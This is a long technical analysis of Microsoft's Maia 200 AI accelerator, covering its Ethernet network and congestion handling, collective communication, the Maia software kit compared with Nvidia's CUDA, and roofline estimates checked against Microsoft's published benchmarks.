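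ATL limits congestion by capping how much unconfirmed data a sender can have in transit. According to ServeTheHome, Microsoft says the network also has hardware-based recovery mechanisms. The four planes should help too, since a chip would keep three-quarters of its switched bandwidth if a switch in one plane failed.

Congestion at full scale is still the least certain part of the design. Maia's switches use an Ethernet feature that tells a sender to pause when a buffer fills up. According to Xu, Su and colleagues, most networks built for this purpose instead give senders credits for the available buffer space. They write that credits use the buffers better and are less likely to leave traffic stuck behind packets bound for a busy destination. In *Microsoft’s Maia 200 Signals the XPU Shift Toward Reinforcement Learning*, the technology research and advisory firm Futurum says the network's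 behavior at about 6,000 chips still needs validation, particularly whether it can avoid congestion "without cascading performance collapse". Microsoft's paper benchmarks data exchange on eight chips, too few to show whether the network can do this at full scale.

ATL is Microsoft's own protocol, but the company's engineers say it influenced Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI networks and supercomputers that Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ultra Ethernet’s Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*. Torsten Hoefler is an author of both papers, so he is well placed to know about this influence but is not a neutral source.

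### An all-reduce, step by step

Suppose that four chips on one tray, A to D, share Llama 3.1 405B and are working on a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Each has a 268 MB list of partial results. They can add up the lists like this:

1. Each chip cuts its list into quarters. It sends the first quarter to A, the second to B, the third to C and the fourth to D, keeping the one that is its own responsibility.
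2. Each chip adds up the four versions of its quarter. Dighe and Levin write that cluster SRAM can buffer the data while the sums build up in tile SRAM, which takes pressure off the HBM.
3. Each chip sends its finished quarter to the other three. All four now have the complete sum.

Every pair of chips has its own direct links, so none of this traffic needs a switch. Each chip sends 67 MB to each neighbor, twice. The slowest connection between two chips provides 300 GB/s, so the exchange takes about 0.45 milliseconds at peak rates. Over the eight switched links alone, it would take 1.0 millisecond.

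The direct links also matter for small messages. Microsoft's engineers estimate that a small message sent through the switches takes up to about 4 microseconds. An all-reduce sends data twice in succession, so it could take 8 microseconds, which is most of the survey's budget of 4 to 10 microseconds. Direct links should be faster because they skip the switches, but Microsoft doesn't publish a figure for them.

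Meta ran this model on Nvidia GPUs with tensor parallelism across eight chips. On Maia that takes two trays, and the all-reduce becomes hierarchical:

1. Each tray carries out the first two steps above. Chip A on each tray now has its own tray's total for the first quarter, chip B has the total for the second, and so on.
2. The two A chips swap totals through the switches and add them. The other three pairs do the same at the same time.
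3. Each tray shares out the finished quarters over its direct links.

Each chip sends only 67 MB through the switches. If each of the eight chips instead exchanged an eighth of the list with every other chip, regardless of tray, it would send 268 MB through them. The hierarchical version takes about 0.6 milliseconds at peak rates, well within the survey's budget for prefill.

The Microsoft Collective Communication Library (MCCL) contains these routines, so most programmers don't have to write them. Dighe and Levin say that it uses hierarchical methods, overlaps communication with arithmetic, and picks an algorithm to suit the size of the data. For small messages, chips send directly to every destination, because no message has to wait for another. For large ones, they can form a ring in which each chip passes pieces to the next. A ring keeps the links busy, but eight chips need seven successive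 steps to collect one another's data, compared with one for the direct method.

Fixed links are less flexible than switched ones. Xu, Su and colleagues point out that direct links tie bandwidth to particular pairs of chips, so much of it can sit idle when only some pairs have data to exchange. Two Maia chips on a tray have at most 350 GB/s of direct bandwidth between them, even when the neighboring chips are idle. Programmers can partly make up for this with the switched links, for example by routing 50 GB/s through them to bring the slowest pair up to 350 GB/s.

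### One Ethernet network instead of two

Large AI systems usually have two networks. A scale-up network connects a limited number of accelerators closely enough to work on one model, often using the chipmaker's own technology. A slower scale-out network, usually based on Ethernet or the similar InfiniBand standard, connects these groups. Maia 200 uses only Ethernet and has no separate scale-out network. xpu.pub's *Microsoft Maia 200* (2026) highlights this reliance on Ethernet as a difference from other accelerators.

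Microsoft expects this design to let it buy switches from competing suppliers and avoid the cost and power use of a second network. Guthrie adds that using the same protocol within and between racks simplifies programming and reduces stranded capacity, meaning chips that stand idle because they are in the wrong place for the work available. Reducing stranded capacity may be the best reason to connect 6,144 chips. Few models need nearly that many, and separate copies of a model don't have to communicate for each token, but a scheduler can assemble a group from whatever chips are free.

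ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's opposing argument that AI data centers need five purpose-built networks, because no general-purpose network can serve every need well. For scale-up, Nvidia uses its own NVLink, which joins 72 GPUs in a rack. Nvidia also offers NVLink to other chipmakers, at 3.6 TB/s per chip to any of 72 chips. Maia's switched links carry 0.8 TB/s, counting both directions. NVLink's bandwidth is 4.5 times as high if Nvidia's figure also counts both directions, and the gap is larger if it counts only one.

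Nvidia sells NVLink, so it has an interest in this argument. Broadcom sells Ethernet switches and has the opposite interest. Broadcom (2026) presents designs that join 128 to more than 512 chips through a single tier of these switches. The survey doesn't conclude which approach is best, although some of its authors work for companies with a stake in the matter. Huawei initially led the group behind one of the designs it compares, and Alibaba's cloud business co-leads the group behind another. According to the survey, Tesla, ByteDance and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, have also published scale-up designs based on Ethernet. Maia's network still has something in common with proprietary ones, because although its switches are standard, a chip from another company would have to support ATL to exchange data with it.

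Xu, Su and colleagues propose judging a scale-up network by how many chips can communicate at the speed a model requires, rather than by how many chips it connects. They estimate that demanding work requires roughly 100 to 500 GB/s per chip. Maia 200's 400 GB/s within a rack is well within this range, but its 133 GB/s between busy racks is near the bottom. For such work, Maia 200 is better thought of as many 48-chip systems with good connections between them than as one 6,144-chip system.

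### Does inference need less all-to-all traffic?

Dighe and Levin defend the lighter network by arguing that inference requires "moderate synchronization", not the "extreme all-to-all pressure of training". This is partly right, because copies of a model run independently in inference, whereas in training, copies that work on different data have to combine their corrections at every step, which can involve thousands of chips.

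Mixture-of-experts models are a problem for this argument because they need all-to-all exchanges in both training and inference. Dighe, Levin and their co-authors write in a later Microsoft paper that these models "often require all-to-all communication at extremely high bandwidths". The hierarchical method also helps less with these exchanges, because chips on a tray can add up their partial results before sending them on, but can't merge tokens bound for different experts.

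For a rough test using the survey's DeepSeek example, suppose 64 chips share the experts, half in one Maia rack and half in another, and the other chips in both racks are equally busy. If tokens spread evenly over the experts, half of the 117 MB that each chip sends must cross between the racks. At 133 GB/s this takes 0.44 milliseconds, which barely meets the tighter budget of 0.5 milliseconds even with every link at its peak speed. If the scheduler scatters the 64 chips over many racks, the time rises above 0.8 milliseconds. Uneven demand for experts would increase both times, while sending the activations in FP8 instead of BF16 would halve them.

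A group of chips that fits in one rack avoids the bottleneck, and its exchange takes less than 0.3 milliseconds at peak rates. Many models could fit in one rack. Kimi K3, the largest public model in the survey, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about seven Maia chips in scaled FP4. DeepSeek reported a minimum of 32 chips for prefill, with tensor parallelism in groups of four. This arrangement would suit Maia's trays and racks.

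Microsoft's case is therefore reasonable for groups of up to 48 chips and much weaker for larger ones. Even on a small system, this network handles all-to-all traffic less well than all-reduce. In Microsoft's own tests, all-to-all peaked at 655 GB/s, about half the rate of all-reduce. Microsoft's engineers note that the trays would also work with other switch arrangements, so an operator could pay for more bandwidth between racks. Deutscher reports that Maia 300's network can shift bandwidth between traffic inside a rack and traffic between racks.

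## The software tools and Nvidia's CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Nvidia released it in 2007 so that programmers could use GPUs, which people then bought mainly for graphics, for other kinds of calculation. A programmer writes a function called a kernel in an extended form of C++, and the GPU runs it in thousands of parallel threads. CUDA's compiler translates the kernel into PTX, an intermediate language that changes little between GPU generations, and Nvidia's driver turns the PTX into instructions for the machine's GPU. An old CUDA program will therefore usually run on a new Nvidia GPU, but it won't run on another company's chip unless someone translates or rewrites it.

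Rewriting one kernel is manageable, but almost two decades of software and expertise have built up around CUDA. Nvidia supplies tuned libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and NCCL for communication between GPUs. Researchers usually develop new methods on Nvidia GPUs and release kernels that run on them. Engineers know Nvidia's debuggers and profilers, and how to make its chips run fast. A company that switches to another chip has to replace every part of this that its programs depend on. Together, a cloud provider's customers could have a huge amount to replace, but a company that runs a few models of its own choosing could have much less.

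### The Maia software kit

Microsoft's replacement for CUDA is the Maia SDK (software development kit). Dighe and Levin outline the version for Maia 200. *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024) describes the previous chip's kit, which had much the same layers, in more detail. It compares that kit's kernel library to cuBLAS and its communication library to NCCL. The other pairings in this table are approximate.

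| Part of the Maia kit | What it does | Nearest equivalent for Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch integration | Runs models written in PyTorch | PyTorch's CUDA support |
| Kernel library | Supplies tuned kernels for common operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN |
| Communication library (MCCL) | Moves data between chips | NCCL |
| Triton compiler | Compiles kernels written in Triton | Triton's compiler for Nvidia GPUs |
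| Nested Parallel Language (NPL) | Gives direct control of memory and data movement | CUDA C++ and PTX |
| Debugger and profiler | Find errors and slow steps | cuda-gdb, Nsight |
| Quantization and validation suite | Converts models to narrow formats and checks the results | Nvidia's Model Optimizer |
| Simulator | Runs Maia code without a Maia chip | Little used, since developers can test on a GPU |
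| Cost calculator | Estimates running costs during development | No close equivalent |

PyTorch is the open-source framework, originally from Meta, in which most researchers write their models. A PyTorch program describes a model as a series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and a backend carries out each one on a particular chip. The Maia backend can run operations one at a time ("eager mode") or pass a group of them to a compiler ("graph mode"). The compiler can fuse neighboring operations into one kernel, which avoids storing intermediate results.

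Triton is a language for writing the kernels themselves. According to PyTorch's introduction, it is based on Python and works on blocks of data. The programmer describes what should happen to a block, and the compiler handles details such as threads and memory access. Philippe Tillet and colleagues presented Triton in 2019. Tillet then joined OpenAI, which released Triton as open source in 2021 and led its development, so All About Circuits describes it as OpenAI's design. Maia 200 runs OpenAI's models, among others, and any kernels that OpenAI wrote in Triton give Microsoft a head start.

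The Triton language is easier to move to a new chip than its compiler is. Meta faced this problem with its own accelerator, MTIA, which, like Maia, relies on software to move data into on-chip memory. According to *Triton for MTIA* (2026), the open-source compiler's methods assume a GPU, which has hardware-managed caches. Meta's engineers kept only the part that reads Triton code and wrote the rest from scratch. Their compiler has to plan each transfer from main memory and overlap it with arithmetic. Microsoft's compiler has to do similar work. On Maia 100, it handled semaphores, data placement and switching between buffers.

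In NPL, the programmer handles all of this. Xu and colleagues, who call the language NEPAL, describe it as simple, low-level and based on C++. Writing low-level code takes much more work than using Triton. On Maia 100, FlashAttention took hundreds of lines in Triton and thousands in the low-level interface the kit offered at the time.

Most developers would use neither level if the kernel library had everything they needed. Shrout reports that Microsoft focused on the most valuable operations after seeing that a fairly small set of kernels takes up much of a model's running time. The simulator helped Microsoft write software before the chip existed. According to Guthrie, AI models were running on Maia 200 within days after the first packaged chips arrived.

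### Porting a model

The weights of Qwen 2.5 7B, the small public model from earlier sections, are only numbers, so the same BF16 file works on either company's chip. Converting them to FP8 or FP4 means testing the model's answers again. This step is easier than it was with Maia 100, which used unusual 6-bit and 9-bit formats. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* notes that the change to standard formats makes models more portable. However, Maia 200 follows an open standard in which 32 numbers share a scaling factor, while Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses groups of 16 and a different kind of factor. A model released in NVFP4 would therefore probably need converting.

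The Python code that defines the model hardly changes. Xu and Ramakrishnan promised that PyTorch models would run on Maia 100 with a "single line change". In their example, the programmer replaces the device name "cuda" with "maia" and adds a line to load Maia's backend.

PyTorch then needs a Maia kernel for each operation. To produce one token, Qwen performs 197 large matrix multiplications, seven in each of its 28 layers and one at the end. Their weight matrices come in only five shapes, so a few tuned kernels can cover nearly all of the arithmetic. The model also needs attention and some minor operations, such as normalization. Maia 100's eager mode supported the operations that popular language models use, which are only a fraction of what PyTorch offers. If a model uses an operation that the library lacks, someone has to write a kernel for it.

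Custom kernels written in CUDA C++ must be rewritten in Triton or NPL. The Maia compiler can take kernels already written in Triton, though they may need some edits. Xu and Ramakrishnan call Triton hardware-agnostic, but Meta's experience suggests that this is only partly true. According to *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), Meta tried to preserve Triton's usual behavior on MTIA, but the hardware forced "notable deviations".

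Microsoft's engineers ported Qwen using the easy method, in which PyTorch calls standard kernels with no extra fusion, and checked the results against GPU software. The method therefore works for at least one conventional model, but it is unclear how much speed it loses. Xu and colleagues report 2,434 tokens a second, which they call more than 70% of the estimated maximum, but this is about five times what the chip's memory bandwidth allows for the single conversation they describe.

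### An attention kernel in Triton and in NPL

Attention is the operation most likely to benefit from placing data by hand. It compares each token's query, a list of numbers, with the earlier tokens' keys to get scores, then applies softmax and uses the results to average those tokens' values. Qwen does this in 28 parallel "query heads", each with its own queries. For a prompt of 16,384 tokens, a table of scores for every pair of tokens would take 0.54 GB per head in BF16, more than the chip's SRAM can hold.

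FlashAttention avoids storing the table. It takes the keys and values a block at a time and keeps three things for each query: the largest score so far, the sum of the exponentials of the scores, and a weighted total of the values. The kernel subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials, so that the numbers don't get too large. If a later block contains a larger score, the kernel first corrects both totals:

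new total = old total × e^(old maximum − new maximum) + this block's contribution

After the last block, dividing the weighted total by the sum gives the exact answer.

In Triton, a programmer would typically write this as a loop that handles one head and one block of, say, 128 queries. The prompt needs 28 heads × 128 blocks = 3,584 runs of the loop. A query attends only to earlier tokens, so an average run needs about half of its head's 8.4 MB of keys and values. If every run fetched them from HBM, the chip would read about 15 GB per layer, which takes 2.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 1.5 milliseconds at the peak BF16 rate, so the tensor units would be idle part of the time.

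Qwen's structure allows a better plan. Its 28 query heads share 4 sets of keys and values, and Maia 200 has 4 clusters. In NPL, a programmer could arrange the work like this:

1. Give each cluster one set of keys and values, along with the seven query heads that use it. Copy the set from HBM into cluster SRAM, where its 8.4 MB takes up less than a fifth of the space.
2. Give each tile a block of 128 queries, and keep the queries and their running totals in tile SRAM.
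3. Bring in keys and values from cluster SRAM, 512 tokens at a time. Use two buffers for each, to overlap loading with arithmetic.
4. Have the tensor unit compute the scores, the vector processor do the softmax step, and the tensor unit multiply the results by the values. Coordinate the units with semaphores.
5. Write only the finished output to HBM.

The chip now reads the keys and values from HBM once, which takes about 5 microseconds instead of 2.2 milliseconds. With scores and totals in 32-bit precision, each tile needs about 0.9 MB for its buffers, less than a third of the 3 MiB beside its tensor unit. Dighe and Levin recommend the same general approach of keeping queries, keys, values and partial scores in tile SRAM as far as possible.

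A good Triton compiler might find a similar plan, and Microsoft hasn't published a comparison of the two approaches for Maia 200. But the plan depends on details that a compiler could easily miss, such as the match between four sets of keys and four clusters. The plan also has to change beyond about 90,000 tokens, when a set of keys and values no longer fits in cluster SRAM, and for models with a different number of heads, which need a different division of work. Each new kind of attention can therefore require another round of tuning.

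Attention is also hard to run near the chip's peak rate. ServeTheHome reports that Microsoft's attention benchmarks peaked at 1.65 PFLOPS. That is only a third of the FP8 limit, possibly because softmax runs on the much slower vector processors. It is still above the BF16 limit, so the kernel must have used a narrower format for at least part of the work.

### What outsiders can do

In January 2026, Guthrie invited developers, AI startups and academics to sign up for a preview of the SDK, and promised "easy model porting" between accelerators. There has been little sign of a wider release since then. In August, Xu and colleagues wrote more modestly that the compilers offer "basic support" for PyTorch and Triton, and they left the software stack out of their paper. In November, Kishan (2026) promoted Maia 300 and Cobalt 200, Microsoft's general-purpose processor, in *Ignite 2026*. Customers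 could rent Cobalt 200 in 14 regions, but Kishan's discussion of the two chips didn't mention the Maia SDK or a way to rent Maia directly.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published full documentation or source code for the kit, and independent accounts of using it are hard to find. Of the two readers who commented on Dighe and Levin's post, one asked for support for PJRT, an open interface that lets frameworks such as Google's JAX use different chips. The other complained about the burden of managing SRAM in software, but was also promoting a product meant to make that unnecessary.

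Amazon has gone much further with Trainium. AWS's *vLLM Neuron Plugin (Beta) Documentation* explains how to run vLLM, a popular open-source program that batches users' requests and manages their KV caches, on the chip. The plug-in's source code is public, and developers start vLLM with the same command as on a GPU. Maia doesn't seem to have a public vLLM plug-in. Microsoft can serve its own models without one, but an outside company would have to build or adapt serving software, even if all its kernels worked.

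### AI-written kernels

Writing kernels is laborious for every new accelerator. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *KernelCraft* that having to write low-level kernels by hand slows new hardware's path to market. AI may reduce this work. Commonly, a model writes a kernel, tests it, and revises it based on the errors and timings. *AccelOpt* (2026) divides the task between an agent that plans improvements and one that carries them out. It keeps several promising versions at each stage and uses a memory of earlier optimizations to guide the search.

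The first version of AMD's open-source system wrote kernels in Triton for AMD GPUs. *GEAK V3* reports that up to 55% of that version's kernels passed their execution tests, with an average speedup of 2.59 times. The current version, its third, works on whole code repositories, so the old success rate is probably a poor guide to current systems. According to a 2025 Hot Chips tutorial, languages with good abstractions, such as Triton, also make it easier for AI models to generate kernels. This should help Maia, which already supports Triton.

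NPL is more difficult because a model's training data will contain far less of it than of CUDA. Meta had the same problem with its own chip, MTIA. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), pretrained models lacked information about MTIA's hardware features and its additions to Triton, so Meta's system supplies them with documentation on the chip's data types, special functions and synchronization methods. Microsoft can do the same with its internal manuals, but outsiders can't without them.

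They also need somewhere to test the results. Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* reports that checking kernels, rather than writing them, became the bottleneck. The checks had to run repeatedly on real GPUs with nothing else running. A simulator can catch many errors, and Maia's predictable timing may make its simulator a better guide to speed than one for a chip with caches, but a developer would still want to confirm the speed on a real chip.

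AI-written kernels could therefore help Microsoft a lot while doing little for outsiders. They could also strengthen Nvidia's position in one respect, because models have far more public code and documentation to learn from for CUDA.

### How much CUDA still matters

One argument that CUDA matters less is that most people who use AI models never write a kernel. They call a model over the internet or write in PyTorch, and don't need to know which chip runs the model. Meta promises "frictionless adoption" of its own accelerators because their software builds on PyTorch, vLLM and Triton. Meta is describing its own product, but it has shipped four generations in under two years, which would be hard if every model needed rewriting each time.

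Microsoft can also spread the cost of hand-tuning over a very large fleet. Suppose 100 kernel engineers cost $50 million a year and the chips they support cost $5 billion a year to own and run. The engineers would pay for themselves by making the chips 1% more productive. A startup that rents $5 million worth of chips could not justify the same team. Deutscher reports that Microsoft expects the Maia series to become its main source of inference capacity over time, which would spread the engineering cost over even more chips.

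CUDA's advantage is also smaller for the fastest kernels than for ordinary programs. Xu and colleagues point out that Nvidia broke backward compatibility when it redesigned its matrix instructions between the Hopper and Blackwell GPU generations. An expert who has to rewrite a kernel for the next Nvidia chip anyway gives up less by writing it for Maia.

The opposing case is that standard frameworks hide hand-tuning without removing the need for it. Google has designed its own AI chips for more than a decade and has its own compilers for them, yet Google's *MaxKernel* calls handwritten kernels "an imperative" for getting the best performance. Few engineers know enough about hardware, compilers and AI models to write them. Microsoft's workload is also less uniform than "one large customer" suggests. The notes to Semi Doped's *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200* describe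 many internal customers with varied needs, and each may want kernels that the others don't.

Limited access to Maia adds to the problem. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attention with a CUDA kernel, anyone with a suitable Nvidia GPU can try it, report bugs and speed it up. For Maia, Microsoft has to do nearly all of this work itself, and a new model may have to run on GPUs until the work is finished.

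For Microsoft's own high-volume services, the first case is more convincing. The company chooses the models, employs the experts and keeps the savings, so working without CUDA mostly means accepting some delay and employing a team of engineers. Maia 200 has hardly reduced everyone else's dependence on CUDA. A developer who wants to leave Nvidia needs a chip they can program, and so far Amazon's Trainium is a much more practical option than Maia.

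## How fast it can run: calculation and measurement

The roofline is a standard way to estimate the most a chip could do on a given piece of work. It takes the lower of two limits:

speed limit = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte", or arithmetic intensity, is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads from HBM. Memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed until the intensity is high enough that the arithmetic rate becomes the limit. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes upward and then flattens at the ridge point.

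For Maia 200 in FP4, the ridge point is 10,145 trillion operations per second divided by 7 trillion bytes per second, or about 1,449 operations per byte. An FP4 weight takes half a byte, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each sequence in the batch. With B sequences, that is 2B operations per half byte, or 4B per byte. Setting 4B equal to 1,449 gives a batch of about 362 sequences. With fewer, the chip spends longer reading weights than computing with them.

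The crossover is also 362 in FP8, because each weight takes twice as many bytes as in FP4 and the arithmetic runs at half the speed. It is 181 in BF16, and probably also in the mixed mode, where the weights are in FP4 but the arithmetic seems to run at the FP8 rate. Groups of FP4 weights share scaling factors, which raise the FP4 crossover slightly, to about 385.

All these figures ignore the KV cache, which makes a very large difference.

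### A worked example

The example is a hypothetical dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token. It has 120 billion weights in FP4. Each token of context adds 160 KB to the KV cache, roughly what 80 layers need if each stores keys and values for 8 heads of 128 numbers, at one byte per number. Every user has a context of 8,000 tokens.

1. The weights take up 60 GB of the chip's 216 GB, which leaves 156 GB for caches. Each user's cache takes 1.28 GB, so 121 users fit.
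2. On each step, the chip reads the weights and all the caches, or 60 + 121 × 1.28 = 215 GB. At 7 TB/s, this takes about 31 milliseconds.
3. Each user therefore gets about 33 tokens a second, and the chip produces about 3,900 in total.
4. The arithmetic on the weights comes to 2 × 120 billion × 121 = 29 trillion operations. At the FP4 peak this takes 2.9 milliseconds, so it uses about 9% of the chip's peak rate.

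More memory would allow a larger batch, but arithmetic would still not become the limit. With 8,000-token contexts, each additional user adds 0.18 milliseconds of cache reading to the step and only 0.024 milliseconds of weight arithmetic, so output would stay below 5,500 tokens a second however many users the chip could hold. Cache reading and weight arithmetic take equal time per user when the context is about 1,000 tokens long. For any longer context, memory bandwidth limits this model's decode speed at every batch size, and the crossover at a batch size of 362 does not occur.

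Total output depends heavily on the length of the context:

| Context per user | Users that fit | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip | Share of peak FP4 rate used by weight arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 487 | 32 | 15,800 | 37% |
| 8,000 tokens | 121 | 33 | 3,900 | 9% |
| 32,000 tokens | 30 | 33 | 980 | 2% |

The speed for each user hardly changes because the memory is nearly full in every row, and reading all 216 GB takes 31 milliseconds regardless of what data is stored there. To get faster replies, an operator has to leave some of the memory empty or spread the model over more chips.

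### What the example leaves out

Some of the omissions are small. The FP4 scaling factors would take up 3.75 GB and leave room for three fewer users. The example also ignores the arithmetic of attention, the memory for activations, and the pauses between kernels.

Prefill is a much bigger omission. Processing an 8,000-token prompt takes 1.9 quadrillion operations on the weights, or 0.19 seconds at the FP4 peak. Attention adds about 0.05 seconds, assuming 64 query heads in each layer and the best attention speed Microsoft has reported. A 500-token answer uses only 0.13 seconds of the chip's decode capacity. If one chip does both jobs in turn, each request takes 0.37 seconds, and the chip's output falls from 3,900 tokens a second to about 1,400.

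An operator can recover some of this by processing pieces of new prompts during decode steps, when most of the arithmetic units are idle. Even with perfect overlap, output would reach only about 2,000 tokens a second, because each prompt needs 0.24 seconds of arithmetic. Keeping the cache from a user's previous message helps more, since the chip then processes only the new text.

Suppose the same 120 billion weights belonged to a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts in each layer, and each token used four of them. Each token would then need only 1/32 of the weights, so for a single user the chip could read those weights and the user's cache in 0.45 milliseconds, compared with 8.8 for the dense model. With 121 users, though, the tokens would together use about 98% of the experts if the choices were evenly spread. The chip would have to read nearly all the weights, as with the dense model,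 but would do only 1/32 of the arithmetic. The crossover for weight reading would therefore rise from 362 sequences to about 11,600.

SRAM changes the example less than one might expect because the roofline already assumes the reuse that SRAM makes possible, in which the chip reads each weight from HBM once per step and uses it for the whole batch.

SRAM can raise the limit when conversations share text. Suppose all 121 conversations begin with the same 4,000 tokens of instructions. The cache for those tokens takes only 8 MB per layer, so a suitable kernel could read it into SRAM once and use it for every conversation. The chip would then read 138 GB per step instead of 215 GB, and total output would rise to about 6,100 tokens a second.

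### Microsoft's matrix tests

In speed measurements from Microsoft's Hot Chips talk, the chip came very close to its roofline in matrix multiplication, according to ServeTheHome. Xu and colleagues describe such tests in more detail and report more mixed results.

They tested 6,143 sizes of matrix on a chip with nine tiles enabled in each cluster, running at 2 GHz. Each test loaded two matrices from HBM, multiplied them and wrote the result back in BF16. These are the best results:

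| | BF16 inputs | FP8 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate at 2 GHz | 1,180 TFLOPS | About 4,700 TFLOPS |
| Ridge point | 169 operations per byte | 674 operations per byte |
| Range of intensities tested | 85 to 5,000 | 95 to 4,600 |
| Best result where arithmetic is the limit | 99.69% of peak rate | 96% of peak rate |
| Best result where memory is the limit | 51.4% of peak bandwidth | 56% of peak bandwidth |

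The excellent results to the right of the ridge point are good evidence that the semaphores and data-movement engines can keep the tensor units busy, as Microsoft designed them to do. To the left of that point, the chip reached little more than half of its memory bandwidth. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small matrices in that range, and report that the chip used more than 50% of its bandwidth once the inputs and output together passed 113.5 MiB.

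If the chip in the worked example achieved only 56% of its bandwidth, each step would take 55 milliseconds instead of 31, and output would fall from 3,900 tokens a second to 2,200. That may be too pessimistic, because a large model has large weight matrices, which are easier to read efficiently. But the tests aren't enough to tell, because they barely cover the conditions of decode. In BF16, the intensity of a matrix multiplication can't exceed the number of tokens the chip is processing. An intensity of 85 therefore needs a batch of at least 85, whereas decode for a single user has an intensity of about 1.

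Xu and colleagues also give no matrix results for FP4, although Microsoft uses FP4 to compare Maia 200 with Trainium3. Supplying the tensor units with data should be no harder in FP4 than in FP8, since the units take in the same number of bytes per cycle in both formats. Maia 200 can therefore probably get close to its FP4 peak, but Microsoft hasn't published a measurement.

The tests also don't show whether the chip can sustain these speeds within its 750 W power limit. Xu and colleagues describe the 2 GHz clock as "unthrottled". They repeated each multiplication only until the total time passed one millisecond, and a chip can run that briefly at a speed that would overheat it in a minute.

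One of their figures may be a misprint. They write that the chip exceeded 90% of its BF16 peak on multiplications of more than 58 "Tflop", or 58 trillion operations. Two square matrices would need about 30,000 rows each to require that many operations, and multiplying them would have an intensity of about 10,000, twice the highest in the test. Fifty-eight billion operations would be a much more natural threshold. The difference matters because the 2,048-token Qwen multiplication from earlier takes 278 billion operations, well above 58 billion but far below 58 trillion.

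### The attention result

ServeTheHome gives an "effective peak" of 1.65 PFLOPS for attention, which lies between the chip's BF16 and FP8 limits. How to interpret this figure depends on the number format, but ServeTheHome doesn't give the format, sequence length or head size, and Microsoft's paper has no attention benchmark that would supply them.

Attention uses two matrix multiplications of equal size, one to compute the scores and one to compute the weighted average. If both used FP8, the tensor units were idle about two-thirds of the time, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. If the first used FP8 and the second used BF16, the ceiling would be about 1.9 to 2.0 PFLOPS, depending on the clock speed, and 1.65 PFLOPS would be more than 80% of that, leaving little room for improvement.

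The speed of the vector processors makes the FP8 explanation plausible. With heads of 128 numbers, 1.65 PFLOPS corresponds to 3.2 trillion scores a second. At that rate, the vector processors could perform about 34 operations per score at their 16-bit peak. If the tensor units ran at the full FP8 rate, the vector processors would have time for only 12. Those 12 would have to cover the whole softmax step and the conversion to the next format, and an exponential alone usually takes several operations.

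Even BF16 is possible if Microsoft's "effective" speed includes work the kernel skips. A token attends only to earlier tokens, so a good kernel skips about half the table of scores. Some benchmarks count the whole table anyway, which roughly doubles the reported speed.

### The network results

In the Hot Chips network tests, all-reduce in BF16 reached almost 1.3 TB/s, compared with 655 GB/s for all-to-all. ServeTheHome doesn't say how many chips the tests used.

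The all-reduce figure is probably the rate at which each chip sends data in one direction, which would be about 93% of the 1.4 TB/s that its links can carry. It can't be the size of the list divided by the time taken, because each chip in an all-reduce among four or more has to send at least 1.5 times the size of the list, and its links couldn't carry that much data in that time.

The lower all-to-all figure seems to result from the wiring. If the test used eight chips on two trays, each chip would send an equal share of its data to the other seven, so four-sevenths would go to the other tray over switched links that carry 400 GB/s. This would cap each chip's total at 700 GB/s. The 655 GB/s figure is 94% of that, so better software could hardly improve it. By the same calculation, the cap falls to about 430 GB/s for a full rack of 48 chips, because more of the traffic has to go through the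 switches.

Xu and colleagues used eight chips on two trays for their own network test, which measured all-gather, an operation in which every chip collects the data that the others hold. Large transfers reached 94% of the bandwidth limit. Small transfers reached 78% of the ideal based on an estimated 4-microsecond delay through the switches, which implies an actual delay of about 5 microseconds. This raises the earlier estimate for a small all-reduce through the switches from 8 microseconds to about 10, the most that the survey's budget allows.

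### From kernels to tokens per second

A kernel test measures one operation at a time under favorable conditions, so its results don't directly predict how a chip will perform when serving a language model. Users care about how soon the answer starts and how fast it continues, and operators care about how many users a chip can serve at that speed.

Part of the reason is that short pauses between kernels add up. If a model runs 500 kernels for each token and each one starts a microsecond late, every step takes half a millisecond longer. The worked example, with its 31-millisecond steps, would slow down by less than 2%. But Qwen 2.5 7B with a single user, which takes at least 2.2 milliseconds per step, would slow down by about a fifth, even if every kernel ran perfectly. In a real service, requests also arrive at irregular times and differ in length, so some chips wait for work while others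 have a queue.

The delay users will accept matters just as much. In the worked example, the chip produces 3,900 tokens a second if each user can wait 31 milliseconds per token. If the limit is 20 milliseconds, only 62 users can share the chip, and it produces about 3,100 tokens a second. At 12 milliseconds, it can serve 18 users and produces about 1,500. All three figures are for the same chip running the same model at its theoretical best, so a throughput figure is hard to interpret without the delay it assumes.

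*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) proposed dealing with this by measuring latency-bounded throughput, which is how much work a system completes while staying within a set delay. Unlike Microsoft's kernel tests, the benchmark also sets accuracy requirements, so a system can't gain speed by rounding its numbers until the answers get worse.

Microsoft has published one end-to-end result, 2,434 tokens a second in the Qwen test, which is too fast for a single conversation on one chip. A batch of 12 conversations could explain it. The ceiling would then be about 3,300 tokens a second, and 2,434 is 74% of that, consistent with Microsoft's "more than 70%". But Microsoft doesn't mention a batch, and other explanations are possible, such as running the test on several chips. The test, which Xu and colleagues call a "first feasibility study", isn't a usable measure of serving speed.

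Tokens per second under defined service levels still needs validation. Shrout, whose report Microsoft appears to have cooperated with, listed it among the things that needed validation in February 2026.

### Independent benchmarks

No independent measurement of Maia 200 appears to have been published, whether in MLPerf, in its main alternative InferenceX or in a research paper.

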